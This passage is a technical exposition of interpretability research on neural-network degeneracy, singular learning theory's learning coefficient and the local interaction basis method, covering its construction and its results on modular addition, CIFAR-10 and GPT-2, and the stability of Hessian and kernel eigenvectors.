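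Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original. In the example, the two settings' outputs differ by 1, 1 and 2 on the three inputs, so the behavioural loss of one relative to the other is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The behavioural loss is zero at the original parameters, so they are an exact minimum even if training stopped early.

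The errors are all zero at that minimum, so the Hessian of the behavioural loss is 2/n times the Gauss-Newton matrix G, where n is the number of data points. Each entry of G is the dot product of two columns of J, so G is a Gram matrix. If the columns for some parameters are linearly dependent, those parameters can change together without affecting any output to first order, and G has an eigenvalue of zero.

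A free direction is one along which the function doesn't change at all. Every free direction has eigenvalue zero, but the function may still change along a direction with eigenvalue zero when the step isn't very small.

### Three sources of freedom

A weight's gradient is the sending neuron's activation times the derivative of the output with respect to the receiving neuron's input, as in Lin's layerwise kernels. Bushnaq and colleagues derive two sources of freedom from these factors and a third from the ReLU.

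1. **Dependent activations.** Suppose that a layer of three neurons feeds a layer of four, and the third neuron's activation is always the sum of the other two. Any receiving neuron can put less weight on the third neuron and correspondingly more on the first two without changing its input. Each such dependency gives one free direction per receiving neuron, or four here.
2. **Dependent backward gradients.** If two of the receiving neurons always affect the output in the same way, raising a weight into one and lowering the matching weight into the other has no first-order effect. Each such dependency gives one direction per sending neuron, or three here. A larger step may change the gradients themselves, so these directions aren't always completely free.
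3. **ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** When a group of neurons is always on or off together, the layer acts on the group linearly. One can mix the neurons' incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A group of k neurons gives k² free directions. A neuron on its own gives one, the rescaling described above.

For a layer of six neurons, the third source gives 6 free directions if they all fire on different inputs, 12 if they form three pairs and 36 if they all fire together. Similarly, an attention head of dimension 64 always has 64² = 4,096 free directions in its value and output matrices, and two heads that attend to the same positions gain another 8,192 between them. The counts can overlap, so if a group's inputs span only s dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues count s² directions instead of k².

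Exact dependencies are rare in real networks, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat a principal component of the activations as unused if its typical size is below the square root of the behavioural loss they allow. A weight that has no effect on the training data could still matter for an unusual input, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to push such weights towards zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues also prove that removing some of this freedom allows a network to be described with fewer connections. For each free direction that comes from dependent activations or synchronised ReLUs, apart from the ordinary rescalings, the network can be described so that at least one more pair of variables in neighbouring layers doesn't interact. In the first example, dropping the third neuron removes four connections. Fewer connections make a computation easier to trace, but the proof doesn't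 show that the remaining variables mean anything to people. The algorithm in the proof handles approximate dependencies awkwardly, so they propose a more practical choice of axes, the interaction basis.

### Why the Hessian is not enough

Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues can overstate how much freedom a network has. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, instead uses the volume of parameter settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The local learning coefficient λ is the power of ε with which this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. For a single parameter w with loss w², the allowed interval has length 2ε^½, so λ is 1/2. Each further parameter with a quadratic effect adds 1/2, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as 2λ, with λ calculated from the behavioural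 loss.

With two parameters and the loss w₁²w₂², all second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Hessian has rank 0 and both parameters appear free. Either one is free on its own, but not both at once, because the loss is zero only on a cross made up of the two axes. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε has area

V(ε) = 4ε^½ (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

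The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the power, so λ is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1.

The same thing happens in the model f(x) = abx₁ + cx₂. At a = b = c = 0, its behavioural loss is (6a²b² + 2c²)/3. The Hessian has rank 1 there, but the effective parameter count is 2: one for the product ab and one for c. At a = b = 1 and c = 0, the rank and the effective count are both 2. The original model, with θ₁ in place of ab, also has an effective count of 2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ has an advantage over the eigenvalues because it doesn't depend on how a model is parameterized. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that for polynomial networks at certain special points, 2λ is the number of parameters minus the number of dimensions of symmetry.

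The effective count can also depend on how much loss one permits. Consider one parameter with the loss L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where L = 2c⁴, so the behaviour changes at a loss of about c⁴ (Bushnaq and colleagues' paper misprints this as c^¼). Well above that, the quartic term dominates, V is about 2ε^¼ and λ is 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates, V is about 2ε^½/c and λ is 1/2. In between, the slope of log V against log ε is (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²), where w is the edge of the allowed interval. For c = 0.1:

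| Permitted loss | Edge of the interval | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.00000101 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to measure λ at a fixed loss cutoff ε instead of taking ε to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that isn't worth interpreting. They don't settle how to choose the cutoff, but suggest that someone comparing several training runs could base it on the variation between them.

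*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that this choice matters a great deal for Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on predicting closing brackets. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature μ counts as Tμ/(1 + Tμ) effective parameters, where a larger T corresponds to a stricter tolerance. With the three-point model's eigenvalues of 6 and 2, the count is 1.52 at T = 1 and 1.99 at T = 100, and it levels off at 2. In Pythia-1B, however, raising T from 10⁴ to 10⁶ increased the count roughly sixteenfold, because the spectrum has no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest.

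The difference between λ and the Hessian mattered much less. At T = 10⁴, allowing for quartic terms typically changed the estimate by 0.032%. However, Ji and colleagues changed only one attention head or MLP layer at a time, so their measurement would miss free directions that interact across components, as a and b do when they belong to different layers. For a single component close to its trained weights, the Hessian still seems accurate enough, and choosing a tolerance is the harder problem.

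### Whether modular networks have more freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues also use degeneracy to argue that networks should tend to be modular, or made of parts that interact only weakly. Singular learning theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ, although its results are for Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only resembles. If two modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one doesn't affect which directions are free in the other, so the network keeps the free directions of both. If the second module takes a variable from the first as input, only the directions in the first that leave this variable unchanged are sure to remain free. More connections between modules therefore tend to leave fewer free directions and raise λ.

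Weaker connections remove less freedom. In their approximate model, a connection of weight w removes a share 1 − 2 log w/log ε of the freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. At a permitted loss ε of 10⁻⁶, this share is 2/3 for a weight of 0.1, 1/3 for a weight of 0.01 and zero for a weight of 0.001. Two connections of weight 0.01 therefore remove as much freedom together as one of weight 0.1. An investigator could look for modules by dividing a network so that the connections between the parts remove as little freedom in total as possible.

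The argument has large gaps, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. It holds the connections between modules fixed, and nobody has worked out how much freedom comes from varying them. There may be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with low loss. The cost formula also assumes that each connection restricts the parameters independently, which they think is rarely true. The argument gives a reason to look for modules but isn't evidence that trained networks have them.

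### Approximate symmetries in trained networks

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace most of the Hessian's small eigenvalues to an approximate form of the third source of freedom. They start with a linear network that has 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, for a total of 460 weights. Its hidden neurons all behave as one synchronised group, which gives 20² = 400 free directions and leaves 60 nonzero eigenvalues.

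Multiplying negative inputs by 1 − s and raising s from 0 to 1 then gradually turns the linear activation into a ReLU. The eigenvalues for the 20 rescalings stay exactly zero. Almost all the other eigenvalues that started at zero grow in proportion to s², but even at s = 1 they are smaller than the 63 leading eigenvalues. The network's effective parameter count would be about 63 with a loose tolerance for treating eigenvalues as zero, and could reach 440 with a very strict one.

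They also tested a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 images that they had rescaled so that 100 directions accounted for nearly all the variation. Softmax leaves 9 independent outputs for 10 classes, so a linear version of the network would have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. As predicted, apart from 9 outliers, the ReLU network's 900 directions of highest curvature had almost no overlap with the low-curvature directions of the linear version, whereas a random direction would have an overlap of 0.998. Without the rescaling, the change from high to low curvature was more gradual.

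This result gives interpretability researchers a reason not to treat directions with small eigenvalues as redundant. These flat directions barely affect the linear version of the network, so they change the real network's function mainly through its nonlinearity. Discarding all of them would leave roughly the changes that a linear classifier could make. This network reached only 53% test accuracy, and a more capable one might depend even more on its ReLUs.

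### Whether removing redundancy helps interpretation

If removing redundancy isolates what a network has learned, the number of remaining directions should depend more on the task than on the network's size. Matveev, Esser and colleagues, including Bushnaq, tested this in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026). They trained "student" networks of various widths to copy a "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons. They then set all of a student's parameters to zero, restored their trained values only along the leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian, and counted how many eigenvectors it took to recover the student's performance.

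Each extra neuron up to the teacher's width added 21 parameters and about 10.8 necessary directions, while each one beyond it added only about 1.7 directions. With stricter tolerances, the number of necessary directions kept growing. It also grew with width in networks trained on MNIST, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Matveev and colleagues suggest that these networks were still too small for the task, but the MNIST networks' accuracy rose only from about 95% to 97% as the parameter count increased almost sixfold.

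The teacher experiment also shows that redundancy doesn't necessarily consist of spare neurons. Simple pruning methods, which delete individual weights or neurons, had to keep more parameters as the students grew wider. When the researchers deleted whole neurons and recalculated the output weights after each deletion, the number of parameters they had to keep no longer grew with width. So some of the redundancy does consist of neurons that others can replace, provided the remaining weights adjust.

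Ji and colleagues compared this kind of geometry with a circuit in Pythia-1B that they had identified by removing components and observing the effect on bracket predictions. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. Components with a higher estimated learning coefficient tended to matter more when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's effective parameter count tracked changes in its importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). The circuit's components became more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which a count of constraints can't detect.

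The most encouraging results come from a method that keeps only the activation directions that both vary across inputs and affect chosen outputs. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) applied it to three small transformers trained on sequences generated by a four-state Markov chain. Although the models' weights were almost unrelated, the method reduced a 64-dimensional layer to three dimensions in each model. Those three dimensions were enough to preserve the model's accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. The three subspaces pointed in nearly perpendicular directions but carried almost the same information. A linear rule fitted to the activations in each subspace also recovered the Markov chain's eigenvalues. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) provides some theoretical support by showing that, under standard conditions, models that behave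 identically have final-layer activations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant.

In six language models, the same method found a single direction for whether a subject is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. PCA didn't find a direction that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. But Schiffman had chosen the difference between plural and singular verbs as the output, so the method found where the models store a known distinction. The method can't yet list a network's features without being given a task.

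Removing unused directions also leaves duplicates in place. When Schiffman kept training transformers on modular addition after they had generalised, weight decay increased the number of important dimensions from about 15 to 50, because it penalises spreading the computation over many frequencies less than using a few strongly. Every copy affects the output, so none corresponds to an unused direction.

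Another problem is that the behavioural loss averages over all the data, while many features matter only on some inputs. A mechanism for French grammar has no effect on English text, but changing its parameters still affects the average loss on a mixed dataset. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore looks for parameter directions that can be removed on some inputs but not on others, and aims to use as few of them as possible on each input. The goal is then to find which parts of the network matter for each input, rather than to remove redundancy once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's parameters into parts, questions whether there is a single correct way to split them, because networks have so much degeneracy.

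## The interaction basis: how it is built and what it found

The interaction basis is a practical method for removing redundancy from a network. It gives each layer's activations new axes, drops unused directions, and aligns the rest with their effect on later layers. It removes redundancy caused by dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not by ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.

The method's global version, which Bushnaq and colleagues derived from the Hessian, measures each direction's effect on the network's final outputs. Its local version measures the effect on the next layer only, which takes less computation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the local version against PCA. The local version had some success on two small networks but made two language models no easier to understand.

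### Factoring the Hessian

Take one layer of weights. As in Lin's layerwise kernels, a weight's gradient is the activation rⱼ of the sending neuron j times the backward gradient gᵢ at the receiving neuron i. Up to a factor of 2, the behavioural loss's Hessian entry for two weights in the layer is therefore the average over the data of

(rⱼrⱼ′) × (gᵢgᵢ′).

With several outputs, the second bracket becomes a sum over outputs.

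Bushnaq and colleagues simplify this by assuming that activations and gradients vary independently, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. They also assume that different layers are independent enough for each eigenvector of the Hessian to stay within a single layer. Each entry is then Aⱼⱼ′ × Bᵢᵢ′, where the Gram matrix A contains the averages of the activation products and the Gram matrix B contains the averages of the gradient products. Bushnaq and colleagues call these matrices G and K, but they are not the Gauss-Newton matrix and the kernel. James Martens and Roger Grosse had earlier tested both assumptions in small networks and used them to approximate the Hessian with little computation.

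Under these assumptions, every eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of B. If A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 3 and 0, the Hessian for the layer's four weights has eigenvalues 12, 3, 0 and 0. In a real network, A and B are much smaller than the Hessian. A layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries, while A and B have a million each.

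The independence assumption fails if a network uses different neurons for different inputs. Suppose only the first sending and receiving neurons matter on half of the inputs, with r₁ = g₁ = 1 and r₂ = g₂ = 0, and only the second ones matter on the other half. The weight from the first sending neuron to the second receiving neuron never affects the output, because either r₁ or g₂ is always zero. Its exact Hessian entry is 0, but the factored version gives 1/4 because r₁² and g₂² each average 1/2. The factored version also gives 1/4 for the two weights that matter, whose exact entries are 1/2. Lin's layerwise kernel doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies activations and gradients for each pair of inputs before averaging.

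A describes neurons in the sending layer, while B describes neurons in the receiving layer. To get a single set of axes for the sending layer, Bushnaq and colleagues propagate the gradients back through the weight matrix W. This replaces B with M = WᵀBW, which measures how strongly directions in the sending layer's activations affect the output. If W maps a direction to zero, that direction is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue zero.

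The global interaction basis is the set of axes that makes both A and M diagonal. A diagonal A means the features are uncorrelated over the data. A diagonal M means the features' effects on the output don't overlap when averaged over the data.

This choice also removes the arbitrary scaling that misleads PCA. Rescaling a neuron by 10, as in the earlier example, multiplies its diagonal entry in A by 100 and divides its entry in M by 100, so the final features don't change. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that this holds for any invertible linear change to a layer's activations that the next weights undo, apart from sign flips and cases where M has repeated eigenvalues.

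### Building the local version

The local version uses a Jacobian for each layer. Unlike J, whose columns are parameters, a layer's Jacobian has a column for every direction in that layer's activations and a row for every feature in the next layer. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. At the final layer, subtract the mean from the activations and rotate them to their principal components.
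2. Go back one layer. Subtract the mean, rotate to the principal components and drop directions with almost no variance. Then divide each remaining direction by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. This is called whitening.
3. For every data point, calculate the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened directions. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its singular value decomposition.
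4. Rotate the activations to the right singular vectors, which are directions in the current layer. Drop directions whose singular value is close to zero and multiply the others by their singular values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until reaching the first layer.

Whitening makes step 4 possible. Once every direction has the same variance, any rotation leaves the directions uncorrelated, so the gradients alone can determine which rotation to use. (The main text of the earlier paper divides by the singular values at the end. Its appendix and the later paper multiply by them, which makes the most influential features the largest.)

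Because the algorithm works backward through the layers, each layer's basis partly reflects the computation several layers later, even though each step uses only the Jacobian to the next layer. If the algorithm has already dropped a direction in the next layer, anything that feeds only into that direction has a Jacobian of zero, so the algorithm drops it too.

In a deep linear network, the method provably connects each feature to exactly one feature in the next layer. The features in every layer are then the principal components of the final output. For the network that learned about canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, they would be the difference between animals and plants, followed by the differences between canaries and salmon and between oaks and roses. Subtracting the mean removes what all four items have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that the method's axes give the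 fewest interactions in networks with nonlinear layers. The singular vectors do so for any single data point, but using one decomposition for the whole dataset is an educated guess.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation in transformers, because activations at one position in a text can affect those at every later position. To avoid handling each pair of positions separately, Bushnaq and colleagues add up the next layer's features across positions with random signs, then take derivatives. If the derivatives at two positions are a and b, the squared result is either (a + b)² or (a − b)², which average to a² + b², the quantity they need. One random draw per text was usually enough, but the step still took about 24 hours on an A100 graphics processor for GPT-2 small.

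### A case where PCA picks the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, z₁ with variance 100 and z₂ with variance 1, and the next layer is the network's output, which equals 2z₂. The output does not depend on z₁, but PCA still ranks z₁ first because it accounts for 99% of the variance.

The interaction basis method first whitens the coordinates to u₁ = z₁/10 and u₂ = z₂. The output is 2u₂, so the Jacobian is (0, 2) for every data point and the singular values are 2 and 0. The method then drops u₁ and multiplies u₂ by 2. The only remaining feature is 2z₂, which is the output.

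If the next layer also reads the first coordinate, the ranking depends on both the weight and the amount of variation:

| Outputs | Singular value for z₁ | Singular value for z₂ | Interaction basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₂ only | 0 | 2 | Keeps only z₂ |
| 0.1z₁ and 2z₂ | 1 | 2 | Ranks z₂ first |
| 0.5z₁ and 2z₂ | 5 | 2 | Ranks z₁ first |

In the last row, z₁ has a quarter of the weight of z₂, but it ranks first because it varies ten times as much.

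A nonlinear example comes from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, where most of the interaction-basis team worked. A layer of ten ReLU neurons receives a number x, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the ten activations that approximates x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, which is given by the output weights. PCA on the activations probably won't find this direction, because the activations alone don't indicate which one it is. However, the derivative of the output with respect to the activations is the same list of ten weights for every x, so PCA on these gradients does find it, as one commenter on the post noted. An investigator could also have read the direction off the output weights, so the method is more useful when later layers are nonlinear.

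### Interaction graphs and edge ablation

Once every layer has its features, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an interaction graph in which each node is a feature and each edge between neighbouring layers shows how strongly one feature influences another. They measure this influence with integrated gradients. This method scales the whole layer's activations from zero to their actual values, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies this average by the earlier feature's value.

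Suppose a feature in the next layer is the product z₁z₂, with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3. The derivative with respect to z₁ is z₂, which averages 1.5 as it rises from 0 to 3, so z₁ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. By the same calculation, z₂ also receives 3, and these amounts add up to the feature's value of 6. Using only the derivatives at the final values would have given each variable 6, for a total of 12. The size of an edge is the root mean square of these amounts over the data, so positive and negative influences don't cancel.

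Edge ablation tests how many of these edges the network needs. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the next layer with feature j set to zero and keep only the resulting value of feature i. They take that layer's other features from a calculation that leaves feature j unchanged, then run the rest of the network as usual. They remove the smallest edges first and look for the largest number they can remove without hurting performance too much.

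A basis scores well if few edges remain, because a sparse graph is easier to follow. The count could be too high if some small edges matter more than larger ones. Removing edges can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in the network's normal operation.

They also used a standard clustering algorithm to look for modules and, following the degeneracy theory, gave it the logarithms of the edge sizes.

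### Results on modular addition

The first test used five one-layer transformers, trained from different random seeds to add numbers modulo 113. All five reached 100% accuracy.

Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for irrelevant features between the attention and MLP layers. Among the first 25 features in each model, they counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They reported about 14 with PCA (though they list 15) and 3 with the interaction basis. This supports the main idea, but the test is fairly easy to pass because constructing the interaction basis explicitly removes directions that don't affect the next layer. Six of the irrelevant PCA features also came from a single model.

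The gap was larger just before the final matrix, where PCA returned many irrelevant features in every model. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a trivial failure, because one could run PCA after the matrix instead. The middle layer is a better test because it has no equally simple fix.

Being relevant didn't make the features easier to interpret. An easily interpretable feature in this network would usually contain a single frequency, at least in the early layers. The table shows how many of the top ten features in each layer, added up over the layers, had more than 90% of their variance explained by a single Fourier term:

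| Model | Interaction basis | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |

The interaction basis finds 74 single-frequency features overall and PCA finds 68, but this lead comes entirely from the fifth model. Over the first four, PCA finds 63 and the interaction basis finds 61. The interaction basis may therefore be useful when PCA performs very badly, but it usually finds no more single-frequency features than PCA does.

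The results for sparsity were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, the interaction basis needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. In one model, the clustering algorithm mostly separated the frequencies after the researchers adjusted one of its settings, but it did not do so reliably in the others.

The global version gave almost the same results as the local one. In the model used for the comparison, the global version needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, while the local version needed 133 and 82. Looking only one layer ahead therefore seems to lose little, at least in a network this shallow.

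### Animals and vehicles

The second test used small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. They reached only 47% to 48% accuracy, compared with about 41% for logistic regression on the raw pixels, so they probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness.

The interaction basis needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. Keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers was enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy, although there are 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers.

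The interaction basis also revealed a recognisable feature, the distinction between animals and vehicles. In each layer, including the input pixels, one direction accounted for most of this distinction, whereas PCA spread it over several directions. Used as a classifier, the direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network when the researchers summed its probabilities separately for the animal classes and the vehicle classes.

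The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise, or the direction could have a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category. The network's accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Some improvement is unsurprising, because the replacement gives the network information about the correct answer. But the increase is close to that expected from correcting every confusion between animals and vehicles. The network originally put about 88% of images in the right category. If it named the exact class correctly for 47.6% of all images, it was right for about 54% of those in the right category, so correcting every confusion should raise accuracy to roughly 54%. The network seems to use this direction to distinguish animals from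 vehicles, and replacing the rest of the direction's variation did no visible harm.

This is the best result for the interaction basis as a definition of features. The direction is easy to recognise, and changing it had the expected effect. Lin did not run this kind of test on Gemma. However, like the Hessian's outliers, the direction mostly reflects the list of classes. The method may also have been more likely to find this direction because it starts from the principal components of the outputs and works backwards. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, so the main variation in the network's outputs seems likely to be between the two groups. If it is, the method will search each earlier layer for whatever produces that variation.

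### Results on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues ran their main test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. They looked most closely at the activations entering a middle block.

The first four directions were easy to interpret because about 97% of their variance depended only on a token's position in the text. The first separated the opening token from all the others, the second changed steadily with position, and the third and fourth varied in waves. In the interaction graph, the first two had strong edges to most of the attention layer's outputs, as one would expect if attention often depends on position. But PCA found very similar directions without using gradients.

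The other directions were much harder to interpret. Direction 105 had its highest values on the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but other examples didn't fit this description. Three more directions, chosen at random, had no clear meaning either.

Direction 109 shows how a feature can be misread from its extreme examples. Most of the examples with the highest values were the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card, and others were surnames beginning with H. The lowest values were mostly on the token "cos". Neither "Hawk" nor "H surname" explained the examples with intermediate values, which are far more common. A few unusual texts can determine the extremes of a direction even if they have little to do with its usual role. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking more of the intermediate examples, or writing new texts to test a proposed meaning.

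The interactions were also too dense to follow. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in a layer before the model's loss rose by 0.1. Two sets of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so removing even 95% leaves about 29,000. The 0.1 rise also matters, because it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by almost 10%.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction basis needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, though the results were noisy. Its advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model on which the researchers could use more data. More data might also help with GPT-2 small, but they didn't think it worth trying, because they expected the graph to be too dense for the analysis they wanted even if the share of removable edges rose from 80% to 90%. They found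 no evidence of modules in either language model.

### How the researchers explain the failure

In the post announcing *The Local Interaction Basis*, the researchers call the work "mostly a negative result". They suspect the method failed on language models because, like PCA, it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it can't undo superposition. Each axis then mixes several features and has edges to everything that any of those features affects.

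They had known about this possibility from the start. They left out superposition to test the simplest version of the theory first, and because many other researchers were already working on methods that assume superposition.

Superposition would explain why the results were better on the small networks. A modular-addition model that uses a handful of frequencies needs only a few sines and cosines, which fit easily into its 128 dimensions, whereas a language model has to represent a great many words and facts. Bushnaq and colleagues also had the subjective impression that features from sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than their own.

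But the experiments don't isolate superposition as the cause. The method also averages gradients over all inputs, which can mix parts of the network that matter on different inputs, and it doesn't address synchronised ReLUs. Either problem could produce dense interactions, and both could be worse in a language model.

A commenter on the announcement suggested another cause, saturated softmaxes. If an attention head gives almost all its attention to one token, small changes to the activations have hardly any effect, so the gradients are close to zero even if a larger change would matter. Someone replied that this was unlikely to be the cause, because calculating gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results, and that the best guess was superposition.

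Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* still argues that a good method needs information about how later layers use the activations. It describes combining PCA on activations with PCA on gradients as one way to include this information, but expresses doubt that any published method is sufficient in its basic form. The group began to split up the weights directly instead of choosing better axes for the activations. The first result was *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by four of the same researchers and Lee Sharkey. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) then divided each weight matrix into simple parts that can outnumber its dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters.

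## Whether the eigenvectors are uniquely defined

The eigenvectors of the kernel, the Fisher information and the Hessian usually change when someone rescales a neuron and undoes the change in the next layer, whereas the interaction basis stays the same. Critics see this dependence as a serious flaw, because a definition of features shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices. The result can depend on the choice of eigenvectors when eigenvalues are equal, how one writes the parameters, and which inputs one uses to compute the matrix.

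### Near-equal eigenvalues

If two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, every combination of them is also an eigenvector, so the matrix determines the plane that contains them but not a particular pair of directions within it. In the network that learned about four living things, "canary versus salmon" and "oak versus rose" both had a relative singular value of 1. Their sum, "canary and oak versus salmon and rose", is an equally valid singular direction, though it doesn't correspond to a recognisable category.

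Eigenvalues that are nearly equal cause almost as much trouble, because a small disturbance can then turn the eigenvectors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form of it. Let E be the disturbance, ‖E‖ the most that E can stretch a vector of length 1, and δ the gap between the eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest other one. The angle θ by which the eigenvector turns then satisfies

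sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ.

For example, take a 2-by-2 matrix with 1.1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the two axes and its gap is 0.1. Replacing both zeros with 0.05 turns the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees, so the leading one becomes (0.92, 0.38). The eigenvalues barely move, to about 1.12 and 0.98, so someone looking only at the spectrum would hardly notice. The same disturbance has very different effects at other gaps:

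| Gap | Rotation of the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° |
| 0.1 | 22.5° |
| 0.01 | 42.1° |
| 0 | 45° |

At a gap of 0.1, the bound above is 1, which allows any rotation. The classical version uses the gap to the disturbed matrix's eigenvalues instead, and limits the rotation to 24.5 degrees, close to the true angle. Sampling noise may rotate the eigenvectors less than these bounds allow. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a better bound for disturbances that are uncorrelated with the original matrix.

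The problem gets worse further down the spectrum. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the disturbance has size 0.001. By the bound, the first eigenvector stays within 0.2 degrees of its original direction. The tenth eigenvalue is still ten times the size of the disturbance, but its gap to the eleventh is only 0.0017, so the bound no longer limits how far the tenth eigenvector can rotate.

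Yu and colleagues' theorem also covers groups of eigenvectors. For a group, the only gaps that matter are those between its eigenvalues and the rest. If the 2-by-2 matrix were part of a larger one whose other eigenvalues were close to zero, the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors would be stable even though the individual eigenvectors weren't.

More data can't remove a tie between eigenvalues that comes from a symmetry of the task. In modular addition, raising a by 1 (and going from p − 1 back to 0) maps the set of inputs to itself. Suppose the kernel is also unchanged by this shift, and that cos(2πka/p) is an eigenvector. The shifted cosine must then be an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. It is a mixture of the original cosine and the sine of the same frequency, so the sine must have that eigenvalue too, and the eigendecomposition can determine the wave's frequency but not its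 phase.

A more symmetric kernel has more tied eigenvalues. In the untrained modular-addition network, all the waves of *a* had the same eigenvalue because renumbering the inputs in any order leaves the network's wide-network kernel unchanged. Symmetry between classes also produces ties. Gur-Ari and colleagues solved a simple two-class model in which the only two nonzero Hessian eigenvalues are exactly equal.

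### The choice of coordinates

The three-point model, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, has kernel eigenvalues of 6 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. If we write the second weight in terms of a new parameter φ, with θ₂ = 3φ, the model can still compute exactly the same functions. But its derivative with respect to φ is 3x₂, so the second eigenvalue is multiplied by 9. The eigenvalues become 6 and 18, which reverses the order of the features.

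Other changes of coordinates alter the features themselves. If the model stores a correction φ in place of its second weight, so that θ₂ = θ₁ + φ, the eigenvalues are about 8.6 and 1.4. The leading feature on a new input (s, t) is then proportional to s + 1.3t instead of s. Only the space spanned by the two features stays the same. Using the kernel instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix doesn't avoid the problem, because each entry of the kernel is a sum over parameters.

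Different parameter values can also give the same function without any change of coordinates. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this to criticise the idea that networks generalise well when the loss is flat around their parameters. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues multiplied the first layer's weights by α and divided the second layer's by α. This divides the Hessian entries within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². They proved that, at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can do this to many eigenvalues at once.

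Their argument was about flatness, but it applies equally to ranking features by eigenvalue. Take f(x) = abx₁ + cdx₂ on the three points. With all four parameters at 1, the kernel's eigenvalues are 12 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. Changing c to 10 and d to 0.1 leaves the function the same but raises the second eigenvalue to about 200, which reverses the ranking.

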